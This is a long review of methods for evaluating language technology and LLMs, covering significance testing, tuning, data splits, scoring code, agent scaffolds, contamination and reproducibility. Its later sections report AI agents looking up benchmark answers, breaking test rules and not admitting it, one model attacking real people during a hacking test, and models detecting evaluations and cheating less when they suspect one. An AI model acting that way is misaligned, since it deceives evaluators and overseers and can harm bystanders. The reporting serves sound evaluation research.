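None of these methods helps if the test contains the wrong kind of text. For years, researchers tested parsers on the same section of the *Wall Street Journal*. Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared results on that section with results on the Brown corpus, a more varied collection of American English. They found that a p-value just below 0.05 on the newspaper text was a poor guide to which parser would do better on the Brown corpus. Only p-values below 0.00125 predicted this reasonably well.

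Søgaard and colleagues recommended testing across datasets, with each dataset counted as one item. When they did this for their two word-labelling programs, the average difference over the ten datasets was about 0.12 percentage points and the p-value was about 0.14. This test assumes that the datasets are a random sample of all the kinds of text that matter, but researchers mostly use the datasets they have.

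## Was the comparison fair, and can it be repeated?

A significance test can show that system A probably scores higher than system B on questions like those in the test, but it can't show why. Researchers usually credit the new method, but the lead could also come from a confound, a difference between the systems that nobody meant to test. For example, A's developers may have spent a month adjusting A and only an afternoon adjusting B.

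### Unequal tuning

Before training a system, developers choose settings such as the size of the network and how fast it learns. They usually try several combinations, keep the one that does best on the development set and report its test score. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Card and colleagues (2019) showed that the number of tries can change which method wins. They tried 50 random combinations for each of two programs that rated film reviews on a five-point scale. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had the better expected result with up to about ten tries, but a neural network did better with more.

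Their calculation needs only the scores that developers already have. Suppose that each of two methods has had four tries, with these accuracies:

Method A: 76, 77, 78, 79

Method B: 60, 70, 78, 84

The expected best score from n tries is

Σ v × [P(score ≤ v)ⁿ − P(score < v)ⁿ]

where v runs over the scores and P is the share of them that meet the condition. With one try, A can expect 77.5 and B 73.0. With three, A can expect 78.4 and B 80.3, so the better method depends on how much tuning the developers can afford.

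Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average. The formula allows the same combination to be drawn twice, so it gives B an expected best of 81.6 from four tries, although B's four tries reached 84. This can change the winner. With two tries, the formula puts A ahead by 78.1 to 78.0, but averaging over every pair of different combinations puts B ahead by 79.7 to 78.3. Tang and colleagues derived an unbiased version. Their objection does not affect the main point, that the winner can depend on the tuning.

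Dodge and colleagues also rechecked a published finding that ELMo, an early pre-trained network, works better when left unchanged than when trained further for each task. They reached the same conclusion with between six hours and a day of tuning, but the opposite conclusion with ten days.

Readers could seldom check whether the methods had been tuned equally. In a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 conference, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% said how many combinations of settings were tried. Even giving each method the same number of tries may not be fair, because people already know which settings suit a popular method. A comparison is safest when the method with less tuning wins, since more tuning would only increase its lead.

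### Lucky training runs

Training often involves chance, so the same system can get a different score each time someone trains it. *Better Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Machine Translation* (Clark, Dyer and colleagues, 2011) measured this variation in systems whose last training step searched for good settings from random starting points. The researchers ran that step 300 times for each of two Chinese-to-English systems. System A averaged 48.4 BLEU points and system B averaged 49.9, but A's best runs scored higher than B's worst. They also ran the step 50 times for each of two German-to-English systems, which averaged 18.7 and 18.5.

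Most researchers trained each system once. The p-value then depended heavily on which run they happened to get:

| Runs compared | Chinese to English | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| A lucky, B unlucky | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Both typical | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| A unlucky, B lucky | 0.0003 | 0.003 |

For the German systems, the spread of scores suggests that a single run of each would put the worse system ahead nearly one time in five. The usual significance tests don't account for this because they allow for chance in the choice of test sentences but not in training. Clark and colleagues recommended at least three runs of each system, and more when the difference is small. Five runs were enough to make the Chinese result reliably significant, but even 50 sometimes left the German result uncertain.

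Neural networks also start from random numbers. According to Dodge and colleagues, one group that extended BERT reported the best of 20 or 100 random starts to match BERT's published results. Dodge and colleagues praised the group for publishing the whole range of scores.

### Which articles go in the test set?

Researchers who label words by part of speech have long used the same division of *Wall Street Journal* articles into training, development and test sets. After many years, a new program may do well partly because it suits those particular test articles. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, retrained six programs published between 2000 and 2018, each of which had claimed the best result of its time. On the standard split, every program was significantly better than the one before. They then divided the sentences at random 20 times, and did the same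 with a version of the data that a single annotator had relabelled:

| Comparison | Significant on original labels | Significant on new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Collins better than TnT | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| LAPOS better than Collins | 20 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Stanford better than LAPOS | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| NLP4J better than Stanford | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Flair better than NLP4J | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

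Most of the progress was therefore real, but Stanford's lead over LAPOS was doubtful. Gorman and Bedrick thought Stanford had overfitted the standard split. The results with the original labels are weak evidence of this. Stanford scored lower than LAPOS on only two of the 20 splits, and the correction for running 20 tests made it harder for differences to reach significance. With the new labels, Stanford scored lower on 14 splits.

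Gorman and Bedrick recommended random splits. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) replied that random splits are also misleading, because they make the test set too similar to the training set. In the standard split, for instance, the word "asbestos" occurs 15 times in one training article but only once in the test set. Splitting the sentences at random would probably put parts of that article in both sets.

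On seven tasks, Søgaard and colleagues compared results on random splits with results on new text of the same general kind, such as tweets from the following day. Systems did better on random splits in all seven. On a test of whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, BERT made 81% fewer errors than guessing on random splits, but only 45% fewer on new books. The ranking of systems could also change. Removing one layer from a part-of-speech tagger lowered its score on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952, but raised its score on another news agency's articles from 0.927 to 0.930. The researchers conceded that different annotators might explain the part-of-speech results.

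Søgaard and colleagues recommended using several independent test sets or, if these aren't available, deliberately difficult splits, such as training on short sentences and testing on long ones. Szymański and Gorman (2020) estimated the probability that one program beats another across two datasets and three metrics. Søgaard and colleagues objected that such estimates hold only if the datasets are representative.

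LLM rankings can similarly depend on a benchmark's mix of questions. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes an experiment that repeatedly drew 1,000 questions from a larger pool using four different mixtures of subjects. Changing the mixture could reverse the order of two models.

### One translation, several BLEU scores

Two papers can also use the same metric and test set but calculate the score differently. BLEU counts matching words, so the result depends on what the scoring program treats as a word. If a system writes "a well known author" and the reference has "a well-known author", only two of the system's four words match. If the program first splits hyphenated words, all four match.

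Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored one system's translations using three common ways of preparing the text. The German-to-English scores were 31.2, 31.7 and 33.0, and ignoring capital letters raised the highest to 34.2. Across 12 language directions, the gap between the highest and lowest of the three scores averaged about one point, as much as many papers reported as an improvement. Readers could not correct for the differences by a fixed amount, because the method that gave the highest score for German to English gave the lowest for English to Russian.

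Papers often left out these details. Post tried to work out which method seven influential papers had used, but the answer was unclear for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs. A popular English-to-German test set also had two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences, and many researchers did not know this. Post had made a similar mistake in an early workflow, which changed the scores by half a point.

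### Prompts and answer formats

With LLM benchmarks, scoring code has become a problem again. A multiple-choice benchmark fixes the questions and the answer key, but a program called an evaluation harness presents the questions to the model and determines which option it chose. The harness can search the model's written reply for a letter, or it can calculate the probability the model assigns to each option and take the most probable one.

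*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the same saved replies scored from 54.59% to 90.37% under three different rules for finding the answer in the text. In another experiment, Qwen3-14B scored 75.80% on MMLU with one harness setup and 21.10%, which is worse than guessing, with another. The second setup looked for the answer letter at the start of the reply, but the chat format did not reliably put it there. Someone who saw only the score could easily have blamed the model for this scoring error.

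Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, tested how much scores and rankings change when an evaluator makes only defensible choices. Twelve openly available models answered the same 3,679 questions from four benchmarks under 26 setups. Six setups used each of four prompt formats, with the options in a different order each time, and the remaining two scored the options by probability. The models always gave their most probable answer, so chance in sampling played no part. The four models that came first under at least one setup had these scores:

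| Model | Standard setup | Lowest | Highest | Setups won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4-31b | 88.0% | 30.6% | 88.6% | 16 |
| llama3.3-70b | 83.2% | 52.0% | 83.2% | 1 |
| qwen3-14b | 79.9% | 55.9% | 80.4% | 8 |
| mixtral-8x7b | 62.9% | 47.6% | 66.1% | 1 |

Relabelling the options was enough to change the winner. Gemma won all 12 setups that labelled the options with plain or bracketed letters, and Qwen won all six that used digits, usually by wide margins. Llama and Mixtral each won one setup, by one and three questions respectively, which is too close to mean much.

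Every model came close to its highest score under the standard setup, so the wide ranges reflect formats that the models handled badly. The very low scores need more careful interpretation because the study did not separate wrong answers from replies that the harness could not read. Much of the variation also came from the two probability setups, which some evaluators would not use for chat models.

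Parupudi also found that neighbouring models in the ranking were practically tied on the questions where neither model's result ever changed. This is weaker evidence against the ranking than it seems, because only 2–9% of the questions were this stable for both models, which left little room for a difference to appear.

Rankings are sometimes much steadier. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for the public sector, compared 15 models using prompts that ranged from generic to specific. Changing the prompt typically moved a model's overall score by 0.034, about 14% of the gap between the best and worst models. Strong models stayed well ahead of weak ones, while those in the middle changed places. This is compatible with Parupudi's result, because Parupudi varied much more than the wording and found that the scoring method mattered most.

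### More attempts, more reasoning

An evaluator also decides how many attempts a model gets. LLMs usually pick each word partly at random, so a second attempt may succeed where the first failed. A model that solves 40% of tasks on any one attempt would solve 92% within five attempts, if the attempts were independent. Comparing that figure with another model's 50% on one attempt would repeat the tuning problem in a new form.

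The same applies to the reasoning budget, the amount of text a model may write before it answers. Developers tune a system once, but its users pay for extra attempts and reasoning on every task. A graph of score against cost, like the tuning curves Dodge and colleagues proposed, would be more useful to those users than the highest score alone.

### The scaffold around an agent

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the program that gives the model its instructions and tools and runs its commands. Both affect the score. On SWE-bench Pro, where agents have to change real software, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, observes that a similar point had already been made about tests without agents, and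 that the SWE-bench community has gradually rediscovered it.

Small tests make it hard to measure how much the scaffold affects a model's score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a test of three models with four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to 0.267, or four tasks. But chance could move the score in a single trial by about two tasks, so the researchers did not treat the result as a formal test.

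The scaffold matters much more on some benchmarks than on others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similarly different scaffolds rank the same models. The rankings were similar on CORE-Bench Hard (0.852, range 0.631–0.947) but much less similar on a web-browsing benchmark (0.151, range 0.004–0.577). Both estimates are rough, but their ranges do not overlap.

Sometimes the scaffold mainly affects how many tokens (pieces of text) a model uses. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a test of three models with three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another. Two of the scaffolds also gave agents a different version of a programming tool from the one the grader used. In 13 trials, the agent rebuilt part of the software with its version of the tool, and the grader then crashed.

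Whether the scaffold is a confound depends on what the evaluation is meant to find out. A company choosing a coding agent wants to know how well the whole product works, but a researcher comparing models needs to test each one with several scaffolds. Spärck Jones made the same distinction in 1994 when deciding whether students belonged to the system or its environment.

### The Zigglebottom Tagger

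Other researchers could find many of these confounds by repeating the experiment, if they had the software. In *Empiricism Is Not a Matter of Faith* (2008), Pedersen describes a reader who wants to use the fictional Zigglebottom Tagger. Its inventor will not send the program, so the reader spends three months rebuilding it from the article, and the result performs no better than an older tagger. A year later, the inventor admits that a student wrote the code and has since graduated. The code that finally arrives is incomplete and barely runs.

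Pedersen thought that most researchers left their software unreleased through lack of forethought rather than on purpose. By the time someone asked for it, it was too late to tidy up. He suggested planning the release from the start, with one team member acting as a demanding new user who insists on easy installation and identical results. Journals might one day accept experimental papers only with working software. Otherwise, he argued, the field should stop giving so much weight to small differences in score.

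Releasing software does not ensure that it will keep working. Gorman and Bedrick originally picked nine part-of-speech taggers, all with software available, but three failed to compile or run properly.

### Small choices that nobody wrote down

Pedersen later helped investigate a failure to repeat his own results. Fokkens, van Erp and colleagues (2013), in *Offspring from Reproduction Problems*, describe experiments with programs that measure how similar two words are, using a database of word meanings called WordNet. The programs rank 30 pairs of words, and researchers compare the order with human judgments. Fokkens and colleagues used the same versions of the software and database as Pedersen but got different numbers. They traced the differences to choices such as these:

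- Pedersen had considered every meaning of each word, while they had considered only its meanings as a noun.
- There were two sets of human ratings for the same pairs, one from 1965 and one from 1991.
- Pedersen's program handled ties incorrectly. If three pairs tied for second, third and fourth place, it ranked them all second instead of giving each the average, third.

The first two causes were reasonable choices that papers did not usually mention. A bug in the second attempt also hid the effect of the first choice for a while. The team could find the other two causes only because Pedersen still had the similarity scores for each pair.

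They then systematically varied these choices, along with the database version and other settings. One measure's correlation with human judgments ranged from 0.48 to 0.92. Another ranked anywhere from first to eighth. These are extremes, and most changes were below 0.10, but which measure was best kept changing.

### When the model itself disappears

Pedersen's remedy assumes that researchers have the software and could share it. This is often untrue of a hosted model, which runs on a company's computers and answers requests over the internet. If the company updates the model under the same name, anyone who repeats the test is testing a different system. A different score could then mean that the original result was wrong or that the model had changed. If the company withdraws the model, nobody can repeat the test. Parupudi left proprietary models out of the study because it was impossible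 to run them under controlled conditions.

Hosted models can also be part of the test. In the τ-bench experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 played the customer. If that model became unavailable, later scores would not be strictly comparable with earlier ones, even for agents that anyone can download. The same is true of a benchmark with a hosted LLM judge.

Researchers can still save every reply and let others score it again, as in the experiment with three rules for finding answers. This checks the scoring, but not whether the model would give the same replies if run again.

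### What has helped

Shared scoring code is the remedy that has been in use the longest. Parsing researchers settled on one program, evalb, which Post credits with almost thirty years of comparable scores. Post's own tool, sacreBLEU, downloads the test set, prepares the text in a standard way and prints a line that records all the settings. *TensorBLEU* (2025) calls sacreBLEU the gold standard for published scores. But in their review of translation papers, Marie and colleagues found that even in 2020 some researchers copied BLEU scores from earlier papers without using sacreBLEU. Others compared sacreBLEU scores with those from different tools, or left out the line of settings.

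Some agent leaderboards fix part of the procedure. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, requires official entries to attempt each task five times and keep the standard time and memory limits, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). Entrants still choose their own scaffolds, and the same model's score varies widely depending on the scaffold. Fixing the whole procedure would make scores easier to compare, but the settings chosen could also decide which model wins, as the choice between letters and digits did for Gemma and Qwen.

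Researchers can use a reporting card to publish the details others need to repeat a test. Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026), in *ReproEvalCard*, propose one for systems built around an LLM, with entries that include the prompts, the judge's settings and a record of each step. They checked 55 papers from 2022 to 2025 and found that 75% did not report how randomness was controlled and 61% lacked records of the intermediate steps. They filled in one card as an example, but this does not show whether cards make results easier to repeat.

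Parupudi published item-level results, which show whether each model got each question right under each setup, so anyone can recalculate the study's figures in about ten seconds without running a model. A reader who considers the two probability setups unfair can leave them out and see what changes.

Public code can also expose faults in the test itself. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* cites researchers who found that one of τ-bench's official scaffolds showed worked examples to the model, and that these examples overlapped with the test tasks.

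## Has the system already seen the test?

Those worked examples gave agents a look at part of the test by accident. A score predicts how a system will do on new items only if the test items really are new to it. This can go wrong in three ways, which people often confuse:

- Tuning on test data. A developer tries each version of a system on the test set and keeps whichever scores best.
- Reuse. A whole field works on one test set for years, and researchers build on the ideas that raised scores on it, even though no single group does anything improper.
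- Contamination. Test items, or close copies of them, are in the model's training data.

### Test sets wear out

Shared tasks have guarded against tuning to the test set from the start. At MUC-3, groups froze their systems before they saw the test articles. But a test set of this kind works only once. After the groups had studied their results, the next conference needed new articles and a new answer key. Benchmarks avoid this work by reusing the same items, often with the answers hidden.

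Hidden answers can still leak out through the scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on leaderboards like those of Kaggle, a company that hosts prediction contests. Suppose a leaderboard uses 4,000 yes-or-no questions. An entrant who knows nothing about the subject can do the following:

1. Submit 1,000 sets of random answers. Each scores about 50%, some slightly more and some slightly less.
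2. Discard every set that scored 50% or lower. The 500 or so that remain have an average score of about 50.6%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the remaining sets gave.

The last submission will get about 61% of the 4,000 questions right, but only 50% of any other questions. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting because each submission depends on the scores of earlier ones. A researcher who keeps every change that raises the score and drops the rest is doing a milder version of this, even without bad intentions.

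The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's remedy, shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. With a best score of 80.0% and a margin of 0.5 points, a submission that gets 80.3% still shows as 80.0%, while one that gets 80.6% shows as 80.5%. The entrant can no longer collect small strokes of luck. If n is the number of test items and k the number of submissions, the worst-case errors grow roughly as follows:

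Ordinary leaderboard: √(k / n)

Ladder: (log k / n)^(1/3)

Increasing submissions from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the first by 10 and the second by 1.26. The guarantee is weaker if an entrant opens several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test set must then grow roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

Reuse has sometimes done much less harm than the theory allows. Blum and Hardt obtained the files from a Kaggle contest on judging the quality of photographs, in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions. Kaggle used 3,600 test items for the public leaderboard and kept 8,400 for the final ranking. If teams had overfitted to the public items, their public scores would have been better than their final ones. Among the 50 best submissions, the public scores were slightly worse, by no more than chance would explain. Rescoring the contest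 with the Ladder changed only a few places in the top ten.

This was one contest, and its entrants knew that the final ranking would depend on other items. Kaggle's forums also had many complaints about inflated public scores. But Blum and Hardt offer a plausible reason why the harm may be limited. People who use the test set only to check whether a new system is well ahead of their previous best are already more or less following the Ladder's rule. Gorman and Bedrick's part-of-speech tagging results also suggest limited harm, since most of the progress on one much-used test set remained when they split the data differently.

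### When the training data is the web

In 2003 a name-finding program learned from 946 articles, and the organisers could ensure that none of them was in the test set. LLMs learn from much of the public web, which includes many benchmarks, along with copies and discussions of them. Developers may train on a test without knowing it, and outsiders often cannot check because companies seldom release their training data. A newer model has usually learned from a more recent copy of the web, so it may beat an older one partly because it has seen more of the test.

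Suppose a model can truly solve 60% of the items on a benchmark and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of them. It gets all of the memorised fifth right and 60% of the rest:

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68

A model that can solve 60% of a test's questions and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of them scores 68%, which ranks it above an uncontaminated model that can solve 65%. If s is the share a model can solve and m is the share it has memorised, its score is s + m(1 − s). Weak models gain the most. With a fifth memorised, a model that can solve 30% scores 44%, and one that can solve 90% scores 92%. A significance test does not correct for this, because memorised answers raise the score every time.

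There is plenty of evidence that models have seen popular tests. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation*, a review of the problem, mentions that Qwen and Aquila2 models could repeat examples from the mathematics benchmarks MATH and GSM8K word for word. It also cites a finding that GPT models did much better on coding problems published before their training cutoff than on later ones. But the later problems may have been harder, so this comparison is less conclusive than word-for-word repetition.

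### How to detect contamination

The most direct way to check whether a system has seen a test is to search its training data for long sequences of words from the test. This requires access to the training data, which usually only the developer has. The search misses paraphrases and translations. It can also raise false alarms. For example, if a reading test uses a Wikipedia passage, the passage will be in the training data even if the questions and answers are not.

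*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to test for contamination without the training data. Many benchmarks are files of items in no particular order. A model that has never seen the file should assign the published order no higher probability than any other, but one that has memorised it may assign question 2 a higher probability when it follows question 1. The evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to the whole file, then repeatedly shuffles the items and recalculates it. If the published order is more probable than every one of 999 shuffles, the p-value is 1 / 1,000. The shuffling test at MUC-3 used the same logic.

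The method could detect a test set of 1,000 items that had appeared only a few times in the training data, even in a fairly small model. Oren and colleagues used it on four public models and found little evidence of widespread contamination. But *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a study of multilingual benchmarks, applied it to other open models and flagged all of them for contamination except one version of Google's Gemma. The two results are compatible because the models and datasets were different.

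A flag shows that the model has probably seen the file, but not how much this raised its score. The calculation needs the model's probabilities, which companies do not always reveal. It can also miss a model that saw the items in another order. If a benchmark file keeps related questions together, a model may assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one even if it has never seen the file, so the test can flag it wrongly.

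A third method is to write a parallel test, with new questions in the style of the old ones. Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8K and called the new test GSM1k. Here are four of the models with clear drops in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). The last column uses the formula above to estimate the share of GSM8K that a model would have to have memorised to explain its drop:

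| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop | Share memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 12% |
| math-shepherd-mistral-7b-rl | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 29% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 20% |
| Gemma 7B | 51.9% | 47.6% | 4.3 | 8% |

Yi had the largest drop with the standard prompt, but math-shepherd's is arguably more worrying because a model that already solves three quarters of the questions has less to gain from memorization.

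The estimates assume that the two tests are equally hard. If GSM1k were slightly harder, even an uncontaminated model would lose a few points. Developers also sometimes train models on artificial problems that closely resemble a benchmark. This would help more with GSM8K than with other tests, so a model's score could drop on GSM1k even if it had memorised no questions. A parallel test stops being new once someone puts it on the web.

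### Two coding benchmarks fall in one year

SWE-bench, introduced in 2023, was exposed to contamination from the start because its tasks are real bugs from 12 public software projects, and the fixes are public too. The model has to change the software so that it passes tests the model cannot see. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review the tasks and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability.

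OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked for contamination. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the fix, and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns to see what they remembered. Each of the three could reproduce the fix or the exact task text for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given little more than the task's ID. This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores. GPT-5 also knew the fixes and could have revealed them in its questions, although a second model checked the clearest cases for this.

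Memory was especially useful because many of the hidden tests were faulty. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed and found serious faults in about 82 (59.4%). One task could be passed only by adding an option called "edit_only", which the description did not require, so a good programmer who had never seen the project would probably have failed. GPT-5.2's reasoning included both this option and roughly when the real project had added it.

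OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Models' best score there rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, this time because about 30% of the tasks were broken. If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would have been around 70%. Some of the tests accepted incomplete fixes, which may explain part of the gap between 70% and 80.3%.

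Agents could also solve a task by looking up the fix, even if they had not memorized it. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool and its own models, examined how Claude Opus 4.8 had solved tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. In 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the fix, for example from the project's history or the web. When Cursor closed off the history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

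Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of Opus's 87 points (63%), but its score fell by only 14 points when it could no longer retrieve them. It could apparently have worked out about three quarters of those fixes itself, so counting the retrieved fixes greatly overstates how much retrieval inflated the score.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents because some models copied fixes. After the firm replaced it with a different test, OpenAI's Codex rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73.

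Models also look up answers in tests other than software repair. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs tests in which models have to break into simulated computer systems while following stated rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked sometimes tried to go outside those rules, for instance by searching the internet for solutions. Asking the models afterwards did not reliably reveal these attempts. AISI has people read the records of its published tests, which is slow but has caught every such attempt that it knows of.

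### Models that recognise a test

A model can also detect that it is being tested when it has not seen the particular test before. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of runs, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, repeats the figure. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as models from other companies that also detect tests.

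The 96% measures recall, not precision. A model that suspected a test in every conversation would reach 100% without being able to tell tests from real use. Models do mistake real situations for tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during a hacking test, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. When the situation was recreated, the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that these people were part of the simulation.

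It matters more whether recognising a test changes what a model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they recognised a test. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, improving them if the description was right and worsening them if it was wrong.

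In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, LessWrong user peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when an added line said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly changed the rate for the older Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. These results seem to disagree with Hsu and Arnesen's, but the two may be compatible, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. The experiment was small, covering one task and taking a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

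Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit records for Mythos 5.2, signals inside the model linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that this figure does not show whether the choices got better or worse, or by how much.

Earlier NLP appears to have no close precedent for a system that acts on a guess about why it has received an input. A MUC-3 system would fill in the same template for an article whether the article came from a test set or from an analyst. Systems that relied on annotation artifacts did better on a benchmark than elsewhere only because the benchmark's text was different. The closest early objection is Mann's comparison of evaluations to military inspections, in which people learn what the inspector looks for, but Mann was describing the people who prepare for an evaluation,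 not the system.

If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, that is a serious problem for tests of behaviour, which are supposed to show what a model does when it is not being tested. Tests of ability are less affected, since a model that tries harder on a mathematics test still has to solve the problems.

### Hidden, refreshed and private tests

Evaluators can protect a test by hiding only the answers, by replacing the items regularly or by keeping everything private. They give up different kinds of openness:

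| | Can outsiders read the questions? | Can outsiders check the answers? | Is it the same test next year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden answers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Refreshed | Yes, after each round | Yes, after each round | No |
| Private | No | No | Yes |

Hiding the answers is the easiest safeguard but also the weakest, because anyone can work out the answers to public questions and post them, and entrants can learn from the scores on repeated submissions.

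Organisers who refresh a test with new items each round need to keep those items secret only until the round is over, and can then publish them. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation* favours this approach and compares it with school examinations, whose setters assume that students have seen all the earlier papers. But someone has to pay for new items every round, and a model that scores 70% this year may be no better than one that scored 65% last year, because the new items may be easier.

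Private tests can keep the same items for longer, but the public has to trust whoever owns them. Cursor, for example, runs an internal benchmark built from its users' coding sessions and, as Epoch AI notes, publishes the resulting leaderboard. A company that also sells a model has an interest in the ranking. Outsiders also cannot check a private test for broken tasks, such as the hundreds OpenAI found in the public part of SWE-Bench Pro. Nor are the items completely secret, because an evaluator testing a hosted model has to send the questions to the company that runs it, which could later train on them unless it has agreed not to.

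Evaluators can encrypt a test instead of withholding it. MTOB, a translation benchmark, was published in encrypted form, so people can unlock and read the data but programs that collect web pages cannot. This works until someone posts an unencrypted copy. Evaluators can also publish some of the items and keep the rest private. If the two parts are equally hard and a model does much better on the published items, it has probably seen them before.

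## Do better scores mean more useful systems?

A model can do well on an encrypted test it has never seen and still be of little use to the people who pay for it. Extrinsic evaluation can show whether a system's output helps anyone, which intrinsic scores cannot, but it takes longer and costs more. Researchers have argued since the 1981 panel about how far intrinsic evaluation can substitute for extrinsic evaluation.

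Whether a measure is intrinsic or extrinsic depends on what the evaluator counts as the system. *Coherent Approaches to Evaluation*, a summary of a talk by Spärck Jones, gives the example of a translation program whose output people correct by hand. If the system is the program alone, translation quality is intrinsic and the ease of correcting it is extrinsic. If the system includes the editors, the speed at which they finish a translation is intrinsic, and the translation's value to someone scanning foreign literature is extrinsic. An office could therefore show that a program saves its editors time without knowing whether readers benefit.

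### English against SQL

By the 1980s, many database interfaces accepted English, but few researchers had tested whether they were useful in practice. *A Field Evaluation of Natural Language for Data Retrieval* compared one such interface with SQL, a formal language for querying databases, in a real workplace. An SQL user has to know the exact names the database uses and follow a strict grammar.

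The researchers varied several factors at once and balanced them, which keeps one language from getting all the easy requests or all the best users. They analysed 87 work tasks, for which people typed 1,081 queries, or about 12 per task. They looked at tasks and queries separately, which matters because, as Tennant had found with PLANES, a high success rate per query does not mean users complete their tasks.

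SQL did better on a variety of measures, although the English interface took less effort to use. People also did much worse than the researchers had expected from laboratory studies. The researchers attributed this to the complexity of the workplace and generous grading in the laboratory. Stricter grading would fix the second problem, but workplace complexity is harder to reproduce in a laboratory, where the questions have usually been simplified beforehand.

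The result comes from comparing one interface with one query language, so it is weak evidence about later systems. Even then, an occasional user might reasonably have preferred the interface that took less effort.

### Finding a job for a weak system

Church and Hovy were more hopeful. In *Good Applications for Crummy Machine Translation* (1993), they argued that an evaluation's success often depends on the choice of application, and that finding a better application might matter more than improving the program. They doubted that any single measure of translation quality would suit every use, but thought that choosing a use often made it fairly clear how to evaluate the program.

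A good application, in their view, sets reasonable expectations, makes economic sense and appeals to its intended users. It also uses the machine's strengths without competing with people at theirs. If a translation program makes a serious mistake in a third of its sentences, a publisher would have to pay someone to find and correct them all, and might do better to start from scratch. But a chemist who wants to know which ten of 200 foreign abstracts deserve a proper translation can put up with most of the mistakes, even though the program's intrinsic score is the same.

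Church and Hovy acknowledged that a well-chosen application is likely to make a system look good. Tennant's users had also done better on problems written with PLANES's strengths in mind. The chemist example is more convincing only if real chemists have that problem.

### What the American evaluations assumed

In *Automatic language and information processing*, Spärck Jones (2001) returned to the large US evaluations after they had been running for many years. She credited them with real improvements, especially in speech recognition, but objected to the idea that a system has a core ability that researchers can perfect in the laboratory and then plug into any application.

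In document search, the TREC workshops judged each document separately. Suppose a user wants to read about laser printing, and a system's top ten results include two relevant documents with almost the same content. The score counts both as useful, but a user who has read one may learn almost nothing from the other, or may want something different by then.

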